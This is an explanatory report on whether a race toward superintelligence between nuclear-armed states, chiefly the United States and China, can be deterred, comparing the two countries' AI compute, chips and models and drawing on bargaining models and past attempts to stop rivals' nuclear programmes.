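# Can an AI race among nuclear-armed states be deterred, and which countries are likely to lead it?

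## What a race in advanced AI is, and what it would mean to deter one

An AI race is a competition between states, and between the companies they host, to build the most capable artificial intelligence first. President Trump has described the stakes as "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The United States and China lead the field, and both have nuclear weapons. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach human-level AI. The original Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs during World War II.

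Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote both statements but doubt that the race described in them is under way. China, at least in public, neither talks nor acts as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China. Rendall et al. still worry that such talk could start a race, because China may feel it has to join in if it believes the United States is racing.

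### The terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the work of building them. These models are among the most expensive, mainly because of the compute, or processing power, needed to train and run them. Analysts often measure compute in H100-equivalents, multiples of what one H100 chip from the American company Nvidia can do. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), AI policy researcher Miles Brundage explains that compute interests governments so much because a handful of firms make the best chips, each chip can do only so many calculations a second, and large data centres are hard to hide. A rival can therefore estimate how much compute a country has. It cannot detect better algorithms this way, though they let a developer get more out of the same chips.

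Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across a wide range of tasks, but definitions vary widely. Rendall and colleagues define it as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. James Fearon, a political scientist who also writes in the Perry World House volume, applies the term to everything from today's language models upward, because people have claimed revolutionary military effects for AI at every point in that range. Some writers think AGI has already arrived.

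Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Fearon calls this sort of description "more of a placeholder than a definition" and would rather ask what such a system could not do. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. That seems right, but Fearon's complaint still matters for deterrence, because it is difficult to forbid a rival to pass a threshold that nobody can describe.

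States might fear a rival's small lead because AI can help build better AI. If each generation speeds up work on the next, the leader could pull away quickly, a process researchers call an intelligence explosion. This might give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that even nuclear-armed rivals could no longer resist it.

### What nuclear weapons prevent

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) puts the world total at 12,187 warheads in January 2026. The United States and Russia owned almost 86% of them, and China had about 620.

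China's smaller arsenal does not leave it defenceless, because deterrence depends on how much of an arsenal would survive an attack. A state has a second-strike capability if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack on it. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace described on the 80,000 Hours podcast how states maintain this capability. The United States spreads its weapons over silos, submarines and bombers. Russia and China move some of theirs around on trucks, and the United Kingdom relies on submarines alone. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that destroyed everything except a single submarine could still lose its cities.

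Lalwani lists three ways to remove a state's ability to launch a second strike: destroy its whole arsenal at once, disable the networks that carry the order to launch, or build missile defences good enough to stop the missiles that are left. To be decisive against a nuclear-armed state, an AI lead would presumably have to make at least one of these possible, or provide some way to bypass the arsenal altogether.

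Short of that, a nuclear-armed state that falls behind is still well protected, though not against everything. Winter-Levy points out that the American economy is roughly 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States cannot push Russia very far on the matters Moscow cares about most. Territory and the survival of the regime are the usual examples. Export controls and trade pressure are far less serious than threats to these, but a missile strike on a data centre in the rival's own country is not.

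### Three things a state might want to deter

To deter someone is to discourage them from acting by making the act seem not worth it. Biddle (2020) describes the two standard methods in *Coercion Theory*. Deterrence by punishment threatens retaliation, while deterrence by denial makes the act unlikely to succeed. NATO uses both. Its ground forces train to stop a Russian advance (denial), and American nuclear weapons back them up in case they fail (punishment). With AI, punishment might mean sanctions or a strike on something the rival values, and denial might mean wrecking the project whenever it came close to success. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which relies on threats to disable rival projects.

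Writers on AI often speak of deterrence without specifying what a rival should be deterred from doing. It could be attacking, completing a superintelligence, or deciding to race in the first place.

Deterring an attack is a familiar task, even if AI makes the weapons stranger. It only requires the rival to keep refraining from attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) limit themselves to a goal close to this in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They propose making the United States resilient enough to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

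Stopping a superintelligence project, or a race, requires much more. Companies in both countries are already building frontier AI and expect to profit from it. Thomas Schelling, the economist who shaped much of Cold War thinking about threats, used the term "compellence" for making an opponent do something, as opposed to keeping it from starting. In *The Art of Commitment*, he added that getting an opponent to stop what it is already doing is much the same. Biddle reports a review of five empirical studies by the political scientist Alexander Downes, in which compellence succeeded about 35% of the time. That is not an encouraging starting estimate, though none of those cases concerned AI, and there is no matching figure for deterrence because nobody can be sure why an attack did not happen.

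Schelling's reasons why it is hard to make a rival stop apply fairly well to AI. A deterrent threat can stand indefinitely, but a demand to stop needs a deadline that leaves time to comply, and no one knows when it would be too late to stop an AI project. The demand also has to specify how much must stop. A demand to end spy flights is clear enough. Frontier AI is more like Schelling's example of subversion, which is complex and hard to observe. The same chips can serve a commercial chatbot or a bid for superintelligence, and Brundage doubts that signals visible from outside will alone show which.

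A threat such as "stop or I shoot" also needs an assurance, because it works only if the other side believes that stopping will prevent the shot. A government that shut down its leading project would need to believe that its rival would not carry on and win. It would also have to give way in public, as the Soviet Union did in 1962, when it could not pretend that it had been about to take its missiles out of Cuba anyway. Holding back from invading Western Europe was easier to explain, since the Soviet Union could always say that it had never meant to invade.

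Deterring a rival from completing advanced AI looks easier than deterring it from racing, since the forbidden act still lies in the future. As in ordinary deterrence, the rival could build what it liked as long as it did not cross a set line. But it would have to stop just when it was closest to succeeding, and both sides might fail to recognise that line. A threat against racing at all would apply earlier, when the rival would give up less by stopping, but it would forbid work that both countries regard as normal business.

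Fear of catastrophe may not do the job either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the AGI race with a nuclear standoff in a simple model. In the standoff, a state that waits survives. A state that strikes first pays a cost *I*, wins a prize *V* with probability *π* if it disarms its rival, and otherwise suffers a disaster *D*. Striking pays only if the prize exceeds

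V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

If a first strike has an even chance of working, the prize must exceed 2*I* + *D* for the strike to be worthwhile. If the chance is one in ten, the prize must exceed 10*I* + 9*D*. The worse the war would be, the stronger the case for waiting. In the AGI race, a state that waits still suffers the disaster if its rival goes ahead and loses control. *D* therefore drops out of the calculation, and expecting a larger catastrophe doesn't make racing less attractive.

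That result depends on the assumption that holding back does not make the disaster less likely. This is a strong assumption when two leaders watch each other closely. If one state's restraint led the other to slow down, *D* would matter again.

Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that better hardware and algorithms would probably make any deterrence regime temporary. They also think that deterrence and racing each raise the risk of nuclear escalation, but say they cannot determine which raises it more.

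### Preventive attack and the commitment problem

A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, when no attack by that rival is imminent. A pre-emptive attack, in the usual vocabulary, answers a blow that seems about to fall. (Brundage uses "preemptive war" for an attack on a rival's AI programme, which in these terms would normally be preventive.)

It is not obvious why states ever fight preventive wars, since war is destructive and there is nearly always some division of the stakes that both sides would prefer. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gave the explanations that most later work starts from. States may hide how strong or determined they are, or they may be unable to make promises that the other side can believe. The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both explanations to the approach of superintelligence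 and gives more weight to the second.

Scholars call this the commitment problem. As Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains, the rising state would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, and the declining state would like to accept. But both know that the promise will be worthless once the rising state is dominant. The rising state may be sincere today and still have no way to bind the government that will hold the power later.

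An example with invented numbers shows how this can lead to war. Suppose two states share benefits worth 100 this year and 100 next year. If they fight now, the declining state has a 70% chance of winning, the winner takes everything in both years, and each side loses 20 from the war. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.7 × 200 − 20 = 120 to the declining state. By next year its chance of winning will have fallen to 10%, and a war would be worth less than nothing to it, so the rising state can safely offer it nothing. Peace therefore gives the declining state at most 100, all of this year's benefits and none of next year's, so it attacks. Both states would have done better if the rising state could have made a binding promise of 65 a year, which would have given the declining state 130 and left the rising state with 70 instead of the 40 it can expect from war.

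If nuclear retaliation raised each side's losses from war to 150, fighting today would be worth −10 to the declining state, so it would accept its decline. Nuclear weapons also limit what it loses by waiting, provided that its own arsenal will still work next year. If the rival's AI threatened that arsenal, this protection would disappear.

Powell (2006) found the same mechanism behind preventive wars, pre-emptive attacks and disputes over assets that bring future bargaining power, namely a shift in power too large and too rapid for the two sides to resolve by bargaining. If AI shifted power by a few percent a year, they could adjust their bargain as it shifted, but an intelligence explosion might not leave them time to do so.

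### The argument in four steps

The case for expecting nuclear-armed states to confront one another over AI runs as follows:

1. A few nuclear-armed states hold most of the lead in AI.
2. A large lead could become a decisive strategic advantage.
3. Rivals will not accept that prospect.
4. So they will sabotage the leader, attack it, bargain with it or race it.

The claim about who leads is the easiest to check, because chips and data centres can be counted and models' performance tested, all with some error.

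No state has ever had a superintelligence, so there is no direct evidence that a lead could be decisive. The relevant evidence is technical analysis of questions such as whether AI could find submarines or break into launch networks. Fearon thinks states would still be vulnerable to nuclear attack after AGI, so getting there first would bring no sudden leap in military advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that China and Russia would be rational to treat an American project as a threat to their existence if superintelligence could plausibly break deterrence, even if it were not certain to.

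Whether rivals would accept falling behind therefore depends on what governments believe. The best evidence is what they now say and spend, and what they have done in the past, especially when a rival was close to getting nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues give reasons to expect that governments would do nothing. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and may find it hard to justify a war over research that looks harmless. But they also note that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba. If a government trusted its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, it might accept being behind, and the rest of the argument would not apply.

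Evidence on how states choose between sabotage, attack, bargaining and racing comes from past cases, current negotiations, strategy exercises and formal models. The models disagree less about war than one might expect. Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, in *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, judge the probability of war low in absolute terms, and think a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding shared dangers to a model of the race can create conditions for cooperation. Such work shows what would follow if leaders valued outcomes in a certain way, but cannot show that they do. Proposals such as MAIM are even weaker evidence of what states will do, because they are recommendations about what states should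 do.

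## Which countries lead, and which are likely to

The case for expecting a confrontation over AI starts from the claim that a few nuclear-armed states lead the field, which is true of the United States and China. The United States has roughly three quarters of the world's AI compute and the best models. China is a distant second in compute but much closer in models, and the other seven nuclear-armed states are far behind both. The size of these gaps depends a good deal on what one counts. For example, estimates of China's share of compute range from 5% to 15%.

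### Counting the chips

Most of the published figures come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development. Its best-known estimate is that in May 2025 the United States had about three quarters of the world's cluster performance and China had 15%. A cluster is a large group of chips that work together as one computer. Epoch compiles its list from news reports and company announcements, so it misses sites that nobody has written about, and it often has to infer a site's chips from its power supply. Federal Reserve staff (2026) used the same data and treated the Chinese numbers as a lower bound, because coverage was limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

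Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses earnings statements and analysts' research to estimate how many chips each manufacturer has sold, then divides them among the buyers. This method includes chips in data centers that the press hasn't reported. It estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project on Europe's future, puts China's share in the ownership data at about 5%.

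American companies often build data centers abroad, so the nationality of a chip's owner doesn't show where the chip is. In October 2026, Epoch AI published a third kind of estimate, which uses customs records to track chips. Taiwanese plants package almost every advanced AI chip, so trade data show fairly well where the chips go. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The American share is rising and reached 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news article on the data (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*).

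| What Epoch measured | Period | United States | China | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of known clusters, by location | May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | Misses unreported sites |
| Ownership of chips sold | End of 2025 | at least 71% (five companies) | about 5% | Omits smuggled chips |
| Arrivals of chips, by destination | 2022 to 2026 | 72% | about 10% | Relies on customs records |

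Smuggling explains much of the difference between a 5% and a 10% Chinese share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000, about a third of all the compute in the country. The world total was then about 20 million, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Five per cent of that is 1 million, and adding the median for smuggled chips gives nearly 1.7 million, or 8%.

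The true number of smuggled chips may be higher. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in data centres with 1.9 gigawatts of capacity. If the same ratio holds for the smuggled chips, 1.5 gigawatts would be about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, which is twice Epoch's median but still inside its range. The two estimates need not conflict, because SemiAnalysis was writing almost a year after the period Epoch covered.

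Neither figure includes the chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Epoch AI notes that US rules generally allow this, with some restrictions, so a Chinese developer may have more compute than the chips inside China could provide.

China's share also depends on the unit of measurement. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but 10% of the compute, because its chips are weaker on average. Measuring by electricity also raises China's share, since Chinese hardware uses more power for the same work. In the ownership data, Europe 2031 puts China at 11.5% measured in gigawatts and 5% measured in H100-equivalents.

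Even the H100-equivalent probably overstates the performance of Chinese chips. It compares only peak 8-bit operations per second and ignores memory, networking and software. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same unit for its own estimate but warns against relying on operation counts alone. Software may be the most important omission. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as buggy, unstable and badly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. This matters more now that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of AI compute in China, at least on paper, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports.

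A ratio of about seven to one between the two countries seems the most reasonable summary. It follows from the customs data, and Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution uses it in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026).

### What satellites show at Horinger

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, runs a data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the country's largest. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated its capacity for Epoch, mostly from satellite pictures of the roofs. AI chips give off a lot of heat, so the type, size and number of cooling units on a building indicate how much electricity its computers can use.

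Cottier and Bye left out one of the three zones at Horinger because it has so few cooling towers that its buildings are unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. The remaining four buildings have room for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Three of them appear to be running. In one picture, vapour seems to hang over a cooling tower, and in another the fans have coloured "ghosts", which means they were turning. These three account for 170 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's running record of the site, *Huawei Horinger*.

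Cottier and Bye then matched the buildings' opening dates to Huawei's chip sales, allowing four months between sale and use. They estimated that the site has about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C performs about 76% as many operations as an H100, so the site has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

Colossus 2, the SpaceX data centre in Tennessee that is the largest in the world, has about 14 times the compute of the central estimate for Horinger. Even at the top of the estimate's interval, Horinger would have only an eighth of Colossus 2's compute. Epoch expects Horinger to reach about 104,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2026 and 141,000 in early 2028.

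Horinger seems to be a fair example of China's largest sites. Cottier and Bye searched the country's main data-centre hubs and found just two others likely to match or slightly exceed it. The Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips in the same region, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). Each chip is equivalent to about half an H100, so the finished cluster would be about as large as Horinger is today.

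Comparing the biggest sites exaggerates the national gap, which is closer to seven to one than fourteen to one. China can spread its chips across many medium-sized buildings, and Horinger had used only about 11% of the 910C chips Huawei had sold.

Two analysts using commercial images could tell which buildings were running, which supports Brundage's point that large data centres are hard to hide. But their highest estimate of the compute inside was almost four times their lowest. A government that wanted to deter a rival from exceeding a compute limit would need a more precise estimate, presumably from spies or inspections.

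### Models produced and money spent

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 50 notable AI models from the United States in 2025 and 30 from China. South Korea had five, and Britain, France, Canada and Hong Kong had one each. The list comes from Epoch, whose staff choose models by hand for advancing the state of the art, historical significance or high citation counts. The ratio of 50 to 30 is therefore some evidence of the breadth of each country's research, but little evidence of who has the best model. OpenAI (19), Google (12) and China's Alibaba (11) produced nearly half of that year's notable models.

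The survey's count of data centres is less useful because, as Stanford HAI itself warns, it does not measure their size or computing capacity. A small office facility counts for as much as Colossus 2. The United States has 5,427 data centres, Germany 529, Britain 523 and China 449, but Germany is not ahead of China in AI.

Spending gives a better idea of what each country is building. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in one year, about twelve times as much. Chinese companies also have less revenue to pay for expansion. Epoch estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic.

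### How far behind are Chinese models?

The gap in models is much smaller. Wang puts the American lead at six to nine months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, an article of 27 November, puts it at up to nine months, and Brookings at "several months or more". The lead in months is roughly how long ago American companies had a model as good as today's best Chinese one. This is more informative than a gap in benchmark points, which shrinks automatically as both sides approach the top of a test.

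RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that chip restrictions do more damage to a whole industry than to any one training run, which would explain how a country with a seventh of the compute can stay within nine months of the leader. A company short of chips can still gather enough to train one very good model, but it will have fewer left for experiments and for serving customers.

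If 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents were a third of China's compute, the country had about 2 million at the end of 2025. OpenAI alone used about 1.7 million, according to an Epoch estimate that the institute calls more tentative than its usual work. On these figures, all of China's developers, cloud companies and other users together had only a little more compute than OpenAI. That is still plenty for a few serious competitors, particularly as American developers don't have all of their country's compute either. The five with the most probably used less than half of the world's total, because much of the rest runs things like advertising and recommendation systems.

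Chinese developers can also train their models on the answers American models give, a technique called distillation. Ahmed lists export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the pressures that could widen the gap.

All these comparisons cover only models that outsiders can use. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking. Epoch's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found the model about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws. Anthropic did not put a model of that class on general sale until June, and then with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. A comparison of public models in May would have left out the most capable American system for hacking, an ability governments care about a great deal. In November Axios reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had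 models far more powerful than the ones they were selling.

The public gap therefore probably understates the American lead, although Chinese companies may also be holding models back. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) argues that the gap is narrower than benchmarks suggest, but part of its case is about how widely people use Chinese models rather than how capable they are.

Secrecy about models complicates deterrence. Chinese leaders cannot download an unreleased American model and test it, so they may think they are nine months behind when they are eighteen, or fear a breakthrough that has not happened. This makes it even harder to draw a line that both sides would recognise.

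### The nuclear-armed states that are not in the race

JPMorganChase calls AI "fundamentally a two-country race", between the United States and China, and little about the other seven nuclear-armed states contradicts that. Britain and France each produced one notable model in 2025. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea are absent from Stanford HAI's chart of models by country, although it covers only selected places. South Korea, which has no nuclear weapons, produced more notable models than Britain and France combined.

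Some of the seven may soon have a lot of hardware. Epoch's 2025 list of clusters includes a planned campus in France with about 1.3 million H100-equivalents by 2028, and one in India, owned by Reliance Industries, with about 1.1 million by 2027. If the owners build them as described, each will be at least seven times as large as Epoch expects Horinger to be in 2028. But both plans rely on Nvidia's chips, so they depend on American permission and Taiwanese factories. Europe 2031 projects that France will have 37% of Europe's AI compute in 2031, which works out to only about 2% of the world's.

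It is partly a coincidence that both leaders in AI have nuclear weapons. Their large economies and big technology companies explain their lead better than their arsenals do, and Russia and Pakistan are far behind despite having nuclear weapons. The only two countries with a serious chance of building superintelligence first can each destroy the other's cities, and for deterrence this matters much more than how it came about.

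Both also depend on countries that cannot do the same. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes virtually every leading AI chip, including those that Nvidia designs. These chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked to supply data to the processor without slowing it down, and two of the three leading manufacturers of this memory are South Korean. Printing the finest circuits on silicon requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use very short wavelengths of light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* also lists Japan and Germany among the allies with a decisive advantage in chipmaking machinery and plants.

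| Place | Own nuclear weapons | Part in the supply of AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Design (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD); some high-bandwidth memory (Micron) |
| China | Yes | Most of the rare earths; its own weaker chips (Huawei, made by SMIC) |
| Taiwan | No | Manufacture of almost every leading AI chip (TSMC); packaging |
| South Korea | No | Most high-bandwidth memory (SK Hynix, Samsung) |
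| Netherlands | No | EUV lithography machines (ASML) |
| Japan, Germany | No | Other chipmaking machinery |

Most of these places are American partners, which is why the United States can restrict what China buys. But American chipmakers also depend on China. Ruberry (2026) reports in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* that more than 5% of the equipment and materials they buy comes from China, and that China has about 90% of the rare earths needed for chipmaking. JPMorganChase thinks this dependence has already made Washington reluctant to retaliate against Beijing.

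Taiwan is the most obvious weak point for the United States, because China could cut the flow of new chips to American data centres without attacking American territory. Doing so would also badly damage China's own economy, which Epoch estimates is 2.7 times as exposed as the American one to disruptions in the supply of semiconductors. That estimate covers everything that contains a chip, from cars to washing machines. The relative exposure might well be different for frontier AI alone, because American companies get nearly all their best chips from Taiwan, while Huawei has been moving its production to SMIC, a manufacturer in mainland China. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC began operating its expansion in the United States in 2025, but the world still depends overwhelmingly on its plants in Taiwan.

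### What could change the order by about 2030

Whoever gets most of the chips made between now and 2030 will have most of the world's AI compute in 2030. Today's stock matters less because the total is growing so quickly. The world's AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, so about two thirds of the compute at the end of the year was less than a year old. Epoch's Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the compute in the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

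On that score China's prospects are poor, at least if it has to rely on its own factories. In September 2026 Epoch AI compared Huawei's likely output with Nvidia's:

- Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, worth 880,000 H100-equivalents.
- Nvidia will make about 5.9 million, worth 23 million H100-equivalents.

Huawei's output is thus less than 4% of Nvidia's, and no more than 6% even at the extremes of Epoch's confidence intervals. China's share of the world's compute would fall from 10% to about 5% in 2026 if the world total tripled again, from 20 million to 60 million H100-equivalents, and China added only what Huawei makes. China's stock would grow from about 2 million to 2.9 million.

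High-bandwidth memory is the immediate obstacle. Huawei has been using up a stockpile of foreign memory, and Chinese manufacturers are only beginning to mass-produce their own. If Huawei had only Chinese memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its domestic supply in 2028, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

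As memory becomes easier to get, chip quality becomes the main problem for China. SMIC cannot buy EUV machines and probably will not have Chinese ones until after 2030. Without them, it can fit only about half as many transistors as TSMC into the same area. Huawei's Ascend 950 performs about half as many 8-bit operations per second as Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022, and fewer than Huawei's own older 910C. Huawei gave the 950 smaller pieces of silicon, probably because fewer of them come out defective. The company hopes to catch up by stacking layers of circuits, but its first AI chip of this kind is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia's.

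Forecasts of national shares for the end of the decade therefore favor the United States. Europe 2031 projects that in 2031 the United States will have a little under 70% of capacity measured in gigawatts, China 15%, Europe 5% and everyone else 11%. If Chinese chips remain as far behind in efficiency as they are now, China's 15% of the gigawatts would provide only 6% or 7% of the compute, and Epoch expects the gap in chip performance to grow. Even the 15% looks hard to reach with Huawei's chips alone. China would probably need large imports, legal or illegal, so the forecast depends heavily on US export controls. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers and has an interest in the matter, warns that China could catch up with or even overtake the United States by 2028 with the help of American compute.

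Energy is the strongest argument for China. Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls the American lead fragile because of limited grid capacity, slow permits and political opposition to data centres, and JPMorganChase sees a widening energy gap in China's favour. According to ARI's *The Weakest Link*, American data centres of all kinds used between 184 and 231 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, and Chinese ones used about 140. China therefore already powers its data centres on roughly the American scale, but has a seventh of the AI compute. It lacks chips, and more power stations will not help much until it has them.

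China could overtake the United States after 2030. One contributor to a LessWrong discussion, *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, gives China "a very serious chance" of overtaking in both compute and models once it masters EUV lithography and the United States runs short of power. China would probably need both of these to happen. Slower growth in compute would also help China, because the United States would be adding less each year. Europe 2031 forecasts that growth in the world's compute will fall from about 2.2-fold a year now to 1.25-fold by 2031. Epoch points out that spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and doubts that it can keep growing at this rate unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

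The most uncertain factor is how much AI will contribute to its own development. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders cannot easily check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up too.

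Doubling the pace of AI progress is far short of an intelligence explosion, but it means that nine months of progress equals what used to take eighteen. China could therefore stay nine months behind the United States while the gap in capability doubled. Chinese developers can also use AI in their research, including any American models they can access. But AI systems that do research need chips, and if the number of these systems a country can run comes to matter more than its number of human researchers, America's sevenfold lead in compute will be a bigger advantage than it is now.

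## Earlier attempts to stop a rival's nuclear programme

No state has yet had to decide whether to accept a rival's growing lead in AI when superintelligence seemed to be coming, but several have faced a similar decision over nuclear weapons. They considered attacking much more often than they attacked, and they almost never attacked a state that already had nuclear weapons.

### The Soviet Union and China, 1945 to 1969

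The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. No state has had a better chance to stop a rival from getting nuclear weapons, but the United States had less time than it thought. In July 1949, the CIA still considered 1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb.

The United States first proposed international control of atomic energy, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan. Some American officers and officials wanted a preventive war instead. A few still called for strikes in the 1950s, when the Soviet Union already had the bomb, as Fuhrmann recounts in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. The Truman administration publicly rejected preventive war in 1950, and the Eisenhower administration rejected it in policy papers in 1954. Neither approach delayed the Soviet programme.

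The US nuclear monopoly was weaker than it looks in hindsight. In mid-1948 the United States had only about 50 bombs and little idea where the Soviet programme was, and the Soviet army could have responded to an attack by overrunning Western Europe. Many US officials also thought it wrong to start a war. It is hard to tell which reason mattered most, so the case is poor evidence that a state with a much more usable lead in AI would show the same restraint.

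President Kennedy came closer to acting against China. By 1963 American satellites and spy planes had photographed China's main nuclear sites, but analysts misread the images. They expected a plutonium bomb, and in August 1964 they judged a test unlikely before the end of the year. China exploded a uranium bomb on 16 October.

The options the US considered for stopping China's nuclear programme included tactical nuclear weapons and Taiwanese saboteurs, according to Fuhrmann. In July 1963 Kennedy also had an envoy sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about joint action, but Khrushchev wasn't interested. Kennedy's successor, Lyndon Johnson, let the Chinese test go ahead, so this programme wasn't delayed either.

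Fuhrmann attributes this partly to the likely military consequences. Whitlark's *All Options on the Table* (2021) puts more weight on individual leaders' beliefs. An H-Diplo/ISSF review of Whitlark's earlier work links the decision to drop the military options to optimism on the eve of the test. If Whitlark is right, whether a state attacks a rival's AI project may depend a good deal on who is in office.

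The National Interest's *Preventive Wars* argues that before George W. Bush, the United States did not consider preventive war a legitimate tool against proliferation. This claim describes what earlier presidents did more accurately than what they considered.

In 1969 the Soviet Union considered attacking China's nuclear sites, even though China already had a small arsenal. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border in March. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to such a strike. The Soviets knew some of the sites well because their engineers had helped build them.

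The Soviet Union did not attack, and China's nuclear programme suffered no measurable delay. But China's leaders were worried enough to leave Beijing in October 1969, and they agreed to talks about the border. If Moscow mainly wanted China to negotiate, the threat probably worked. That demand was far easier to meet, though, than one to give up nuclear weapons would have been.

### Iraq, 1981

France was supplying a research reactor, Osirak, to Iraq, which had fought against Israel in 1948 and 1973. Israel did not know what Iraq intended to do with the reactor. France had sold it for peaceful use, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear agency, applied safeguards to it. But Prime Minister Menachem Begin was convinced that Saddam Hussein would use it to make several bombs.

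Before attacking Iraq's Osirak reactor, Israel lobbied France, the reactor's supplier, and in 1977 proposed joint strikes to Iran, which declined. After Iraq invaded Iran in 1980, Iranian jets bombed the reactor but did little damage. The Israeli air force destroyed it in June 1981, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

Iraqi sources make the raid look much less successful. *Revisiting Osirak* concludes that it led Iraq to begin a covert weapons programme, though by a slower and more difficult technical route. Ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. According to the Belfer Center, the Osirak reactor was meant to give Iraq know-how, not to produce plutonium for weapons. Nobody can reliably estimate the delay, because nobody knows when Iraq would have started a weapons programme without the raid.

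Israel's 2007 raid on a reactor in Syria had a better result. Ehud Olmert, the Israeli prime minister, first asked President Bush to bomb the reactor. Bush thought the mission would be easy but expected "severe blowback" from attacking a sovereign country without warning, so Israel carried out the raid alone. Syria bulldozed the ruins, and few governments complained. Each raid hit a programme that relied on one building and was years from producing a bomb.

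### Iran, from Stuxnet to the 2026 war

Iran spread its programme over several sites, some of them underground, which made air strikes less attractive. From about 2007, Israel allegedly relied on sabotage, cyberattacks and the killing of scientists, as Horschig describes in *A Turn to Nuclear Counterproliferation*.

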